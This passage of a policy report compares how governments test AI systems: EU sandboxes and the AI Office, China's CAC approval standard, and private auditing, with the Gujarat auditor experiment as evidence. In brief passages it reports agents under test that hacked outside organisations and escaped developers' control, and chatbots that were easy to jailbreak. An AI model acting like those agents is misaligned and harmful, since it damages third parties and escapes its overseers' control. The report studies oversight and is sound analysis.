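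The company can use these documents later to show that it complies with the Act. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, regulators and notified bodies must take them "positively into account" and speed up their assessments "to a reasonable extent". (Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that governments have approved to assess products before sale.) The documents don't automatically count as proof of compliance, so a notified body could read a good exit report and still repeat a test. Developers may assess many high-risk systems themselves, without a notified body. For those systems, the report mainly helps if a regulator asks questions later.

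Taking part in a sandbox must have the same legal effects throughout the EU, so a company that has used Spain's shouldn't have to start again in Germany. But EU authorities only have to accept the exit report as evidence, so the company's saving will depend on how much checking they skip because of it.

Small and medium-sized companies use the sandboxes free of charge, although authorities can recover exceptional costs. The Commission's draft rules let authorities charge larger companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*.

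### Test facilities for farms, hospitals, factories and cities

Since 2023 the EU and its member states have co-funded four networks of test facilities with about €220 million over five years. They serve farming and food, health care, manufacturing, and cities. For example, the maker of a weeding robot can try it in a real field, and a company with software that reads medical scans can test it with hospitals.

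These facilities could lower the total cost of testing, since a small company can't build a hospital to test one product, and many companies can share the same field or factory. Small companies also pay reduced prices, but this shifts costs to others rather than lowering them. Under the AI Act, sandbox authorities must direct companies to the facilities where relevant, but the facilities' reports have no special legal value.

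The five years of funding end around December 2027, when the first duties for high-risk systems begin. Unless the EU and its member states renew the funding, the subsidy will run out just as companies have the most reason to use it.

### How much of the cost is testing?

The Commission made the best-known official estimate in April 2021, when it proposed the Act. It expected compliance to cost a supplier €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Customers would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

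A study for the Commission, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, gave a higher figure for a company that was not already doing any of the required work.

| Requirement | Estimated cost for one system |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Total | €29,277 |

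The total is about 17% of the system's €170,000 cost. Accuracy and robustness, the category closest to testing, makes up 37% of that total. Testing's share is probably lower, because the category also includes work to make the system more reliable.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank often critical of technology regulation, used the study to estimate that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. CEPS objected that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5% to 15% of the total, and only to companies starting from nothing. The objection is strong, because any competent developer already tests whether its product works. But the Center also pointed out that the headline estimates left out the cost of setting up a quality management system, the written procedures and checks a company uses to control its work. The CEPS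 study put this at €193,000 to €330,000 for a company without one.

That cost limits how much a free test can save a small company. A company that has one high-risk system and has to set up quality management at the lowest price would pay €193,000 + €29,277, or about €222,000. A free test that removed the entire accuracy and robustness cost would cut this by less than 5%. A company with ten such systems would spend about €486,000 and save 22%, because it pays for quality management only once. Free testing therefore saves a larger share of the bill for companies with many products, and small companies usually have few.

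Waiting can also cost more than the test. An authority may take three months to answer an application. In that time, a start-up with five employees paid €6,000 a month each (invented figures) would spend €90,000 on wages, more than eight times the accuracy and robustness figure. It would lose the whole sum only if its staff had nothing useful to do while they waited, but even a few idle weeks would cancel the saving.

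All these estimates predate the final law and don't cover its duties for general-purpose models. They are also far below what companies reported spending on FedRAMP, where the lowest estimate was $300,000. The two schemes have different requirements, but the gap is a reason to doubt that €7,000 will cover a demanding assessment.

### Few sandboxes so far

In August 2025, only Spain had a working sandbox under the AI Act, according to a count cited in *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they would, and 16 had not announced any plans. Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems.

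Twelve systems are too few to lower costs across an industry, but the Spanish authority used what it learned from them to write guidelines, published in December 2025, that any company can read without applying for a place. If the guidelines save 1,000 companies €2,000 each on legal advice (invented figures), the total is €2 million, probably far more than the 12 participants could save on testing. The British institute's free testing software can likewise reach more developers than its laboratory can.

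Older sandboxes in finance offer better evidence. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, opened the first in 2016. It received 146 applications for its first two rounds and accepted 50, and 41 companies went on to test. About 90% of the companies that completed testing in the first round continued towards a wider launch.

That success rate doesn't show that the sandbox helped, because the regulator had picked companies it thought were ready. Giulio Cornelli and three other economists (2020) addressed this by comparing companies that entered early with those that entered later, and with similar companies that never took part. They found that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering, and their chance of raising any rose by half. Investors may have trusted companies more once a regulator was watching them, or worried less about legal trouble.

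This is good evidence that a sandbox can help young companies raise money, which may matter more to them than a cheaper test. The economists didn't measure compliance costs, so their findings don't show that a sandbox lowers them. Financial start-ups also often need a licence before they can trade, so a regulator's help may matter more to them than to the maker of an AI hiring tool. Marcelin also cites a World Bank warning that extra paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits.

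### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Technical standards and national authorities were late, and legislators accepted that this had made compliance more expensive than they had expected.

| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Each country has a working sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
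| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Sandboxes must now open by 2 August 2027, four months before the first high-risk rules apply. Under the old timetable, the two dates were the same. Four months is still short, because a company that applied on 2 August might not get an answer until early November, a month before it had to comply. Countries that open their sandboxes early will therefore help companies much more than those that wait for the deadline.

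The Omnibus also lets the AI Office set up an EU-level sandbox. The Commission had planned one from 2028, according to a Council of the EU document, but the final law sets no date and doesn't oblige the AI Office to create it. The sandbox would cover AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Small companies would get priority, but few could use it. For example, a start-up that builds a hiring tool on OpenAI's model would normally have to use a national sandbox.

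Other changes reduce duplicate testing more directly. A high-risk system that meets the security requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on digital products, is now deemed to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if the paperwork under the Cyber Resilience Act covers them. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where existing product laws give equal protection, so that companies can skip the matching AI Act duties. Small companies can file simpler technical documents, which notified bodies must accept.

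The Omnibus makes the AI Office responsible for the pre-sale assessment of the few high-risk systems that it supervises and that need an outside assessor. At present these are mainly systems for biometric tasks, such as recognising faces or emotions. The Commission must hand the work to notified bodies, which the developer pays directly. Developers therefore save little, but the assessments may be more independent because the Commission, rather than the developer, assigns the work.

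The savings from the Omnibus are hard to estimate. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, reports €5 billion by 2029, but for a wider package that also changes privacy and data rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes to the AI Act "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels mainly gained time. That seems right about the new dates, which postpone costs, but it is too harsh on the cybersecurity rule, which could permanently remove a second round of work.

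EU governments have also agreed on common principles for sandboxes in all fields (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 4 December 2026). The principles include keeping paperwork low for companies and authorities. The Commission proposed them in September as a non-binding recommendation (Divissenko, *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, 2026), so a country that ignores them faces no penalty.

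### The AI Office as a tester

The AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents don't settle whether it complies, or if the model may pose risks across the EU. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's servers or by other technical means, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing. These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, while Britain's institute has no comparable power.

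This power doesn't reduce developers' testing costs. The makers of the most powerful models must still run their own evaluations, including attempts to break the model's safeguards, and an evaluation by the AI Office comes on top. It doesn't end in a certificate that other authorities must accept, so developers pay for one more round of access and save nothing. (Following the EU's Code of Practice can save them some legal work.)

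The AI Office unit with these powers is also small. It had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is far fewer than the British institute has. The AI Office buys some of the expertise it lacks. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million, covering tests for risks such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, as well as software for evaluating agents. This sum is a small fraction of the British institute's annual budget, so the AI Office will probably have to choose a few models to examine closely.

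In October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. It was unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape while their developers are still testing them. If it doesn't, the AI Office could have strong powers over models on sale but much weaker ones during testing, when these accidents happened.

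### Advising and enforcing

A sandbox authority could become too lenient because it advises companies that it or a sister agency may later have to punish. An official who has spent months helping a company design its tests will find it awkward to declare the product unsafe, especially if the company followed the official's advice. The Act adds to the pressure by requiring authorities to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation".

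Marcelin warns that companies might also look for the most lenient authority. EU-wide recognition increases this risk, since a generous exit report from one country counts equally in the other 26. American agencies ran the same risk by sharing FedRAMP's assessments.

The Act gives some protection against regulators favouring companies in a sandbox. Authorities keep all their powers there and can stop a test if nobody can reduce a serious risk. They must tell the AI Office when they stop one, and publish annual reports or summaries of them. If a system uses personal data, the data protection authority must help supervise it. Companies remain liable for harm their tests cause to others. These rules should catch flagrant favouritism, but a regulator can be too friendly without breaking any of them. Giving advice and enforcement to different staff would help more, although a small country may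 struggle to find enough experts for even one team.

Companies have the opposite worry, that an enforcer will use what it sees against them. NIST avoids this problem in its face recognition testing because it can't punish anybody. The AI Act rules out administrative fines under the Act for sandbox participants who keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. It also rules out fines under other laws, but only if the authorities responsible for those laws took part and gave guidance. The Commission can see the exit report only if the company agrees.

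The Act allows an exit report to appear on the EU's information platform only if both the company and the authority agree. But the Commission's draft rules had two separate provisions on publishing exit reports or their main findings. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, asked the Commission to clarify whether one of them applied when a company had refused. Companies would want to know this before applying to a sandbox, since their results could be embarrassing.

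The places may also go to the wrong companies. Companies with lawyers and experienced staff write better applications, and an authority that wants its sandbox to look successful has a reason to choose them. The draft rules could strengthen this tendency by making a project's "economic viability" a selection criterion. The EDPS pointed out that the Act contains no such criterion and that authorities might be unable to judge it. It wanted objective measures if the criterion stayed.

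Free places and simple procedures make it easier for small companies to apply, and the Act requires sandboxes to keep up with demand. But an authority with 12 places and 100 applicants still has to turn 88 away. If it picks the strongest applicants, many of the places will go to companies that would have managed without help. It could instead hold a lottery among applicants that meet a basic standard, which would also let researchers test whether sandboxes work by comparing the companies that got places with those that didn't.

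## China: state testing as a condition of public release

In China, a company needs state approval before it can offer a chatbot or similar service to the public, and officials test the model themselves by asking it questions before they approve it. American developers can refuse federal testing and still release. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs China's approval scheme with its provincial offices. It had approved 1,245 services by the end of October 2026, according to the CAC's notice of new approvals, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

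The legal basis is a set of interim measures from July 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, and exclude technology that a company doesn't offer to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). Services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" must undergo assessment. That phrase is vague, but officials seem to read it broadly, since even Mercedes-Benz's in-car assistant went through the process.

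### Which steps belong to the state

Read on their own, the measures suggest that companies test themselves and the state keeps a list. A draft would have required providers to apply to the CAC for a security assessment before launch. The final text requires providers to conduct the assessment and to file their algorithms under older rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *China Issues Generative AI Regulations* (2023). Those rules, written for recommendation algorithms, let a company file up to ten working days after its service starts.

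In practice, filing a generative AI service means getting permission to launch it. The Guangzhou Municipal Government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the steps.

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Get the form from the provincial internet office | Company |
| Test the model and write a safety assessment report | Company |
| Hand over documents, test questions and test accounts | Company |
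| Check the documents and test the model | Provincial office |
| Review the documents and the model again | CAC |
| Issue a filing number and publish it | CAC |

If the provincial office rejects the application, the company changes its documents or its model and tries again. If the CAC rejects it, the company has to file again.

The company must supply test accounts with and without its content filters, so officials can see what the model produces by itself and how much difference the filters make. British testers can request this comparison but can't require it. The guide doesn't require the company to hand over the model's weights, which limits the damage a leak could do.

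Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a July 2024 *Financial Times* report that the CAC was testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI with batches of questions, many about politics and President Xi Jinping. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said that a special team of officials did the audit in the company's conference room.

### What the model has to pass

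The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard, has set out the requirements since 1 November 2025. It lists 31 types of risk in five groups. The company has to write at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each type.

| Group | Types of risk | Minimum questions per type | Minimum for the group |
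|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values", from inciting subversion to promoting terrorism or pornography | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as revealing trade secrets | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violating other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Wrong or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 20 | 40 |

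These minimums add up to 1,130, so the company can choose the subjects of the other 870. The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random for people to check and at least 1,000 for software to check. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

The standard also requires two smaller sets of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse to answer and one that it should answer. The assessor draws at least 300 questions from each. With 300, the model must refuse at least 285 from the first set and no more than 15 from the second. The second limit prevents a model from passing by refusing anything political, because the questions it should answer include ones about China's political system, history and image. If, hypothetically, 60 of the 300 questions were about these subjects, a chatbot that refused all 60 would have a refusal rate of 20% and fail.

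A 90% pass mark allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, but users may see fewer. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any further processing, so the company's filters can still catch some of the bad answers. If they caught nine in ten (another invented figure), 10 of the 100 would reach users.

Companies must also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and update it weekly, and they must update the test questions monthly. They may not train on any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

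Officials may well ask for more than the standard does, because its testing methods are in an appendix "for reference". Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the regulator wanted 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would refuse, about half of them political. Either the burden has fallen greatly since then or the written minimum understates it. However, the introduction to the standard's English translation expresses doubt that the state can enforce the stricter parts when companies compete so hard and change their models so fast.

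China is still adding rules. New ones for companion chatbots took effect in July 2026, and that month the economic planning agency said it would speed up work on an AI law, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree.

### The cost of waiting

Under China's central testing, each company still bears the expense of building a test, because it has to write its own questions. The company then tests the model, the province tests it, and the CAC reviews it again. The state's test comes on top of developers' own, as in the worst case of the invented example, and Chinese developers also can't launch until they pass.

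That wait is probably the largest cost for many of them. In February 2026, Beijing officials said they had cut the average filing time from four months to two by giving companies individual guidance (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). At the invented rate of $0.5m a day, a 60-day wait would cost $30m, 15 times the $2m that each developer in the example spent on building a test, though a start-up would lose far less.

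A compulsory test that controls entry to the market can therefore become the main compliance cost, even if the test itself is cheap. Beijing may have helped developers most by answering their questions sooner. Cutting the wait from four months to two saved $30m at the same rate, more than making the test free could have saved.

Failing makes the wait longer. When the Hangzhou company failed, its employee said that "the reason wasn't very clear", so staff asked people at other companies what to change. The company passed on the second attempt, but the process took months. Guangzhou's guide now tells companies to make changes based on the provincial office's feedback, which should help if the feedback is specific.

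Uncertainty about how to pass the government's test has created a market for help. Telecom Live's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report on a "cottage industry" of agencies that train chatbots to pass the test. Their fees add to developers' compliance costs, and the coaching may make the test results less informative, as happens when a model is trained on a benchmark.

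Apple's wait was much longer. In July, Tate's *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (2026) said the company would reportedly work with Baidu and Alibaba to offer its AI features there. In mid-October the features still hadn't reached mainland users, nearly two years after their launch elsewhere, according to Tate's *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* (2026). Tim Cook then announced that the features had been approved, according to China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026). The test can't explain all of this delay. Western chatbots are blocked in China, so Apple also needed Chinese partners, and negotiating with them presumably took time.

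Companies may also face overlapping duties. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of Chinese AI law from the firm Han Kun, describes separate filing duties for recommendation algorithms and for synthetic media. A video app that recommends clips, generates voices and includes a chatbot could fall under three sets of rules.

### Reusing an approval

Companies that build on an approved model can use a less demanding process called registration. It applies to apps that call the model directly, for example through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. The local internet office handles registration. Guangzhou's guide exempts these companies from the safety assessment report, but they still have to provide test accounts and other documents.

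Registration is now the busier route. In 2025, the CAC approved 446 services and local offices registered 330 apps, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Subtracting MLex's cumulative totals from the CAC's for October 2026 gives 497 new approvals and 520 new registrations in ten months. September and October alone accounted for 133 of those approvals and 224 of the registrations.

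Of the scheme's parts, registration most clearly reduces duplicate testing. If each of the 955 apps registered so far avoided a $50,000 assessment (an invented price), their makers saved about $48m in total. The government could arrange this easily because it only had to accept its own earlier result.

A company that builds on another company's model may still have to go through the full process. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) reports that the Mercedes-Benz assistant uses a model from Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, but still passed a review by several national authorities. Mercedes-Benz may have changed the model too much to qualify for registration. This lighter route also favours companies that already have approved models, since a small firm can avoid a long wait by renting one instead of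 training its own.

Reuse is riskier when an app gives the model new abilities, because a chatbot that gave harmless answers in the CAC's test could do damage if it can send emails or run code. Test results can also become outdated when a developer updates its own model. The standard leaves companies to assess safety after important updates, and the CAC recorded only one change to an existing filing in September and October. With more than 1,200 services on the list, many models must have changed in that time, so some approvals probably describe versions that are no longer in use.

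### What the test measures well and what it misses

The scheme seems to achieve its political aim. *Controlling information in the age of AI* asked three Chinese chatbots the same questions in Chinese and found that all of them followed the government's line on the political system and territorial claims. The test can't be the only reason, because companies also train their models on an already censored internet and know that the state can punish them later.

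Some of the benefits are unrelated to politics. *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*, a *Wall Street Journal* article (Woo, 2025), reported that researchers outside China found Chinese chatbots safer by some measures, with less violence and pornography and less risk of steering people towards self-harm. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, told Woo that some people in the system "deeply care" about AI's effects on children.

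The standard does much less to address dangerous capabilities. None of its 31 risks is specifically about biological weapons, hacking or a model escaping its developer's control. Questions about terrorism or national security might touch on the first two, but the test covers only the content of answers, not what an agent could achieve with tools and many attempts. A 90% pass mark would also make little sense for such risks, since one working set of instructions for a weapon could be enough to cause serious harm. The standard requires companies to watch for attacks on their models and look for hidden backdoors, but the assessor checks this mainly by reading the company's records.

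Sheehan said recent tests had found Chinese chatbots easier to jailbreak than American ones when users wrote in English. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks is consistent with this. Foreign users can also learn little from approval, because it covers the service offered in China. When American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers, much of the censorship disappeared, so other safeguards that companies add after training could disappear too.

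### A tester with a stake in the answers

The CAC doesn't depend on developers' goodwill, but it reports to the government, which is the subject of many of the test questions. The standard counts "harming the national image" as a risk, so an accurate answer about a government failure could lower a model's score.

The government's priorities also affect how strictly it regulates. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that Chinese AI policy has moved in cycles since 2017, with leaders tightening ideological control when they feel strong and favouring growth when they don't. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that at the end of 2025 some officials were reluctant to regulate chatbots too heavily in case China fell behind. A developer whose model passes easily one year can't be sure that a similar model will pass the next.

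About 40 organisations drafted the standard, including the companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, as well as Tsinghua and Peking universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. In its introduction, they argue that generative AI has created so many new security risks that China urgently needs a common minimum level of safety. Developers also have a practical reason to like a written standard, since a published pass mark is easier to plan for than an unexplained rejection like the Hangzhou company's.

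It is hard to know how many companies really support the scheme, because they need the regulator's approval for their next product. The Hangzhou employee who described the failed test asked the *Financial Times* not to name them.

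## Private auditors under public supervision

A government can have private auditors test AI models instead of employing its own testers. It can license the auditors, pay them, choose which company each one examines, or check their work. The FCC moved to private testing for radio equipment, and the draft Great American AI Act would also have relied on licensed auditors. Private testing avoids a queue at a single public laboratory, but auditors who need customers have a reason to please them.

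### Who does the auditing in nine industries

Stein and colleagues compared nine existing audit systems to see when governments do the audits themselves. They began with sectors that governments treat as critical infrastructure, kept those that innovate fastest as measured by patents, and chose a typical product or system in each. Eight of the cases are American: aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, credit ratings, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's supervision of large online platforms.

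They rated each industry low, medium or high on seven factors.

| Factor | Rough measure |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the risks | Length of the technical standards, and the share still in draft |
| Possible harm to outsiders | Britain's National Risk Register |
| Cost of checking a company's claims | How invasive the test is |
| Sensitivity of the information | The strictest secrecy rule that applies |
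| Rarity of the skills | Pay in a similar private job |
| Public attention | Number of Google News results |
| Market concentration | An index that rises when a few firms dominate |

They called the first four factors together "criticality", then ranked the industries by how much of the auditing public bodies did. Nuclear cybersecurity came first, followed by aviation, medical software and online platforms, while radio devices, company accounts and credit ratings came last. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high), follow almost the same order, falling from 2.66 for nuclear cybersecurity to 1.43 for radio devices and company accounts.

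This pattern doesn't settle what to do about AI, whose rating ranges from 1.7 to 2.86. The low figure is below the rating for power grids, where the regulator only helps develop the standards, and the high one is above the rating for nuclear cybersecurity. Some of the measures are also doubtful. A search on the cybersecurity of nuclear plants returned 43 million news results and one on power grids returned 50,000, a gap far too large to reflect a difference in public concern.

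Stein and colleagues did not measure how effective the audits were, so their advice is based on the assumption that a system works well when the auditors' strengths fit the industry's needs.

The advice has three steps. A government should first ask how critical an audit is. If the risks are severe and uncertain, the information is secret or the company's claims are hard to check, the auditor should be a public body or someone the government appoints. Next, the government should ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. Private firms are better suited when there are many audits and little secret information. Finally, the government should pick the kind of auditor that fits both answers. For AI, the advice is that public bodies take part directly in tests that need deep access to a model and concern national security. Private firms, supervised by a public body,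 could run standard benchmarks and audit companies' security and management.

By one estimate, a public body in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of auditing staff. One method was to take the number of auditing staff per billion dollars of revenue in other industries and scale it to a generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. American aviation has 1,822 such staff for $63 billion of revenue, or about 29 per billion, which would mean roughly 720 people for AI. The ratio for medical devices would give about 160, and the ratio for radio devices only six. Revenue is a poor guide, though, because if AI revenue quadrupled, the estimate would too, even if companies released no more models.

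Stein and colleagues also surveyed 11 people with experience of AI auditing, and these answers are more useful because they are based on the tests themselves. An automated benchmark would take one to three people for a week. Probing one model at length with weapons experts could take 10 to 100 people for a month if the risks remain high. AISI has just over 100 technical staff, so at the upper end this one test would occupy nearly all of them for a month. That is a good argument for bringing in private testers, even though this is the kind of test that Stein and colleagues most want public bodies to do.

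### Choosing who writes each test

Thurnherr and colleagues ask the narrower question of who should develop each test. A government could develop it alone, work with contractors, give grants to outside groups, or leave it to AI companies. Their criteria for choosing among these options cover both the risk and the method.

| Criterion | Whom it tends to favour |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Whoever has the right experts |
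| Secret information | Government |
| Urgency | Whoever is quickest |
| Importance of preventing the harm | Government, if private developers' incentives point elsewhere |
| Access to the model | AI companies, or groups that a government helps to get access |
| Cost | Whoever can afford it |
| Skill with the method | Often private groups or AI companies |
| Ease of checking that the test works | Private groups, when checking is easy |

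A government would use these criteria first to identify who could develop a test, then to choose the most suitable candidate. For example, a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon may need classified information and deep access to the model, so the government should write it. A test of how much a model helps people use public information about biology needs neither. Thurnherr and colleagues would have the government fund several outside groups to develop that test, and perhaps also require AI companies to develop tests that others can check.

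The criteria have no weights, so two officials could apply them to the same test and reach different answers. They are still helpful, because a government can use them to choose between public and private testing separately for each test.

Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest that a government could negotiate access to models on private testers' behalf. Testers would then depend less on developers' goodwill. A developer might save money too if it could agree terms with one office instead of with each tester.

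### The argument for leaving most audits to private firms

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that private auditors should do most of the auditing under government supervision, because models change quickly and most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists or to match the private sector's pace. The American centre's small budget and rapid turnover of directors support this argument.

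The proposed audits are also much broader than a test of one model. An auditor would examine the whole company, including its security, how it makes safety decisions, and the models it uses only internally. Models that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face, so a test of the finished product would have come too late. An auditor who looked at how OpenAI contained its models might have spotted the problem.

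Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second requires more confidential information and relies less on the company's own statements, and they want the leading developers to reach it soon. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet audit at the third or fourth level.

The other main argument for private auditors is that government-run testing would concentrate power. Governments already regulate AI companies and make national security policy, and a government that also controlled the testing would have great influence over which models people could use. Anthropic's disputes with the US government and the White House's request that two companies keep their models from British testers make this worry fairly concrete. Private auditors would spread that influence among organisations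 with different incentives.

Governments would still set minimum standards, approve auditors and punish negligent ones. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has supervised American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could take away an auditor's accreditation.

The argument for private auditors is weakest on access. Brundage and colleagues say that governments lack the continuing access to confidential information that audits need, but they also say that most private evaluators have no more access than ordinary users. The British and American institutes often get more access than ordinary users do, and the EU's AI Office can demand it. A law could give access to either government or private testers. Brundage and colleagues also credit the two institutes with finding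 safety problems that developers fixed before release.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI, including AVERI, METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations could gain business or influence from the system it proposes. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and the paper acknowledges the dangers. Frontier AI auditing has only a few large clients, and the paper cites Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors missed enormous frauds, as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their money from so few.

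If customers trusted private audits, the audits could reduce duplicate testing, much as NIST's face recognition tests do. But somebody has to pay the auditor, and Brundage and colleagues expect audits to cost more at higher levels of assurance.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to keep private auditors honest comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollution.

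The state already certified auditors and required them to recertify every two years. Each audit team could audit at most 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. Even so, regulators, auditors and plant operators all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost the auditor about $800. For $480, many auditors presumably weren't taking all the measurements.

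For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system. They randomly put about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for two years.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
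| Average fee | About $480 | About $900 |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeat 20% of the readings, unannounced |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year, up to $1,050 for accurate auditors and as little as $700 for others |

Towards the end, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants audited under the old rules, which showed how dishonest the ordinary audits were. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a type of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of the plants just below the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. A plant that barely passes attracts little attention, and an auditor can invent the reading without measuring anything.

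The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement can't have come only from better auditors joining the trial.

Plants also cut pollution by 28%, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research network that several of the economists belong to. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely imposed severe penalties for small violations. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, over 70% of the regulator's actions were closure notices or orders to cut off its power. An honest audit of an AI company might also change little if nobody acted on a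 bad result.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced about $7,300 in benefits, though they call these figures tentative. The average audit fee almost doubled, and plants under the new rules avoided paying it only because the study's pool of funds covered it. In 2015, Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random across the state, and plants now pay a fixed price. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the 2015 guidelines also require someone to double-check auditors' work.

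### Did public testing make the auditors honest?

The improvement in Gujarat came from changing who chose the auditors, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work. Private firms carried out the audits under both sets of rules, so the improvement did not require replacing them with government testers. Certification and compulsory rotation, which many proposals for AI auditing also include, had not been enough.

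Breaking the financial link between auditor and client may not have been enough either. Duflo and colleagues tested their changes as one package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Auditors were already reporting more pollution in the first year, before the bonuses began. The readings they reported then jumped at the start of the second year, which suggests the bonuses helped too.

A simple calculation explains why the changes work better together. Suppose a lenient report brings an auditor future business worth F. The government checks a share q of reports, and an auditor who is caught loses L. Leniency pays if

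F > q × L.

With invented numbers, if F is $2m and the government checks 20% of reports, L has to be more than $10m to keep the auditor honest. Few small testing firms have that much to lose. If a central body assigns auditors and pays them a fixed fee, F falls towards zero, and a much smaller penalty is enough. But if nobody checks the reports, q is zero, and the auditor can keep the fee without doing the work or take a bribe from the client.

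Gujarat's system would be harder to run for AI, because competent testers are more likely to disagree about a model than about a chimney's emissions. A supervisor could more easily check whether the auditor ran the tests properly than whether it reached the right conclusion.

Assigning auditors at random also works best with many auditors and many clients. Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms in each year of the experiment, while only a few organisations can examine a frontier model closely. Auditors need time to learn how a complex company works, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in such industries might last more than a year. Longer assignments would save money but give auditor and client more time to become friendly.

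### Scale AI as an approved tester

In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute approved Scale AI, a company that sells training data and testing services to AI developers, as its first outside evaluator. The two planned to develop tests together. Developers could then have Scale run the tests, and the developers would decide whether to share the results with the government.

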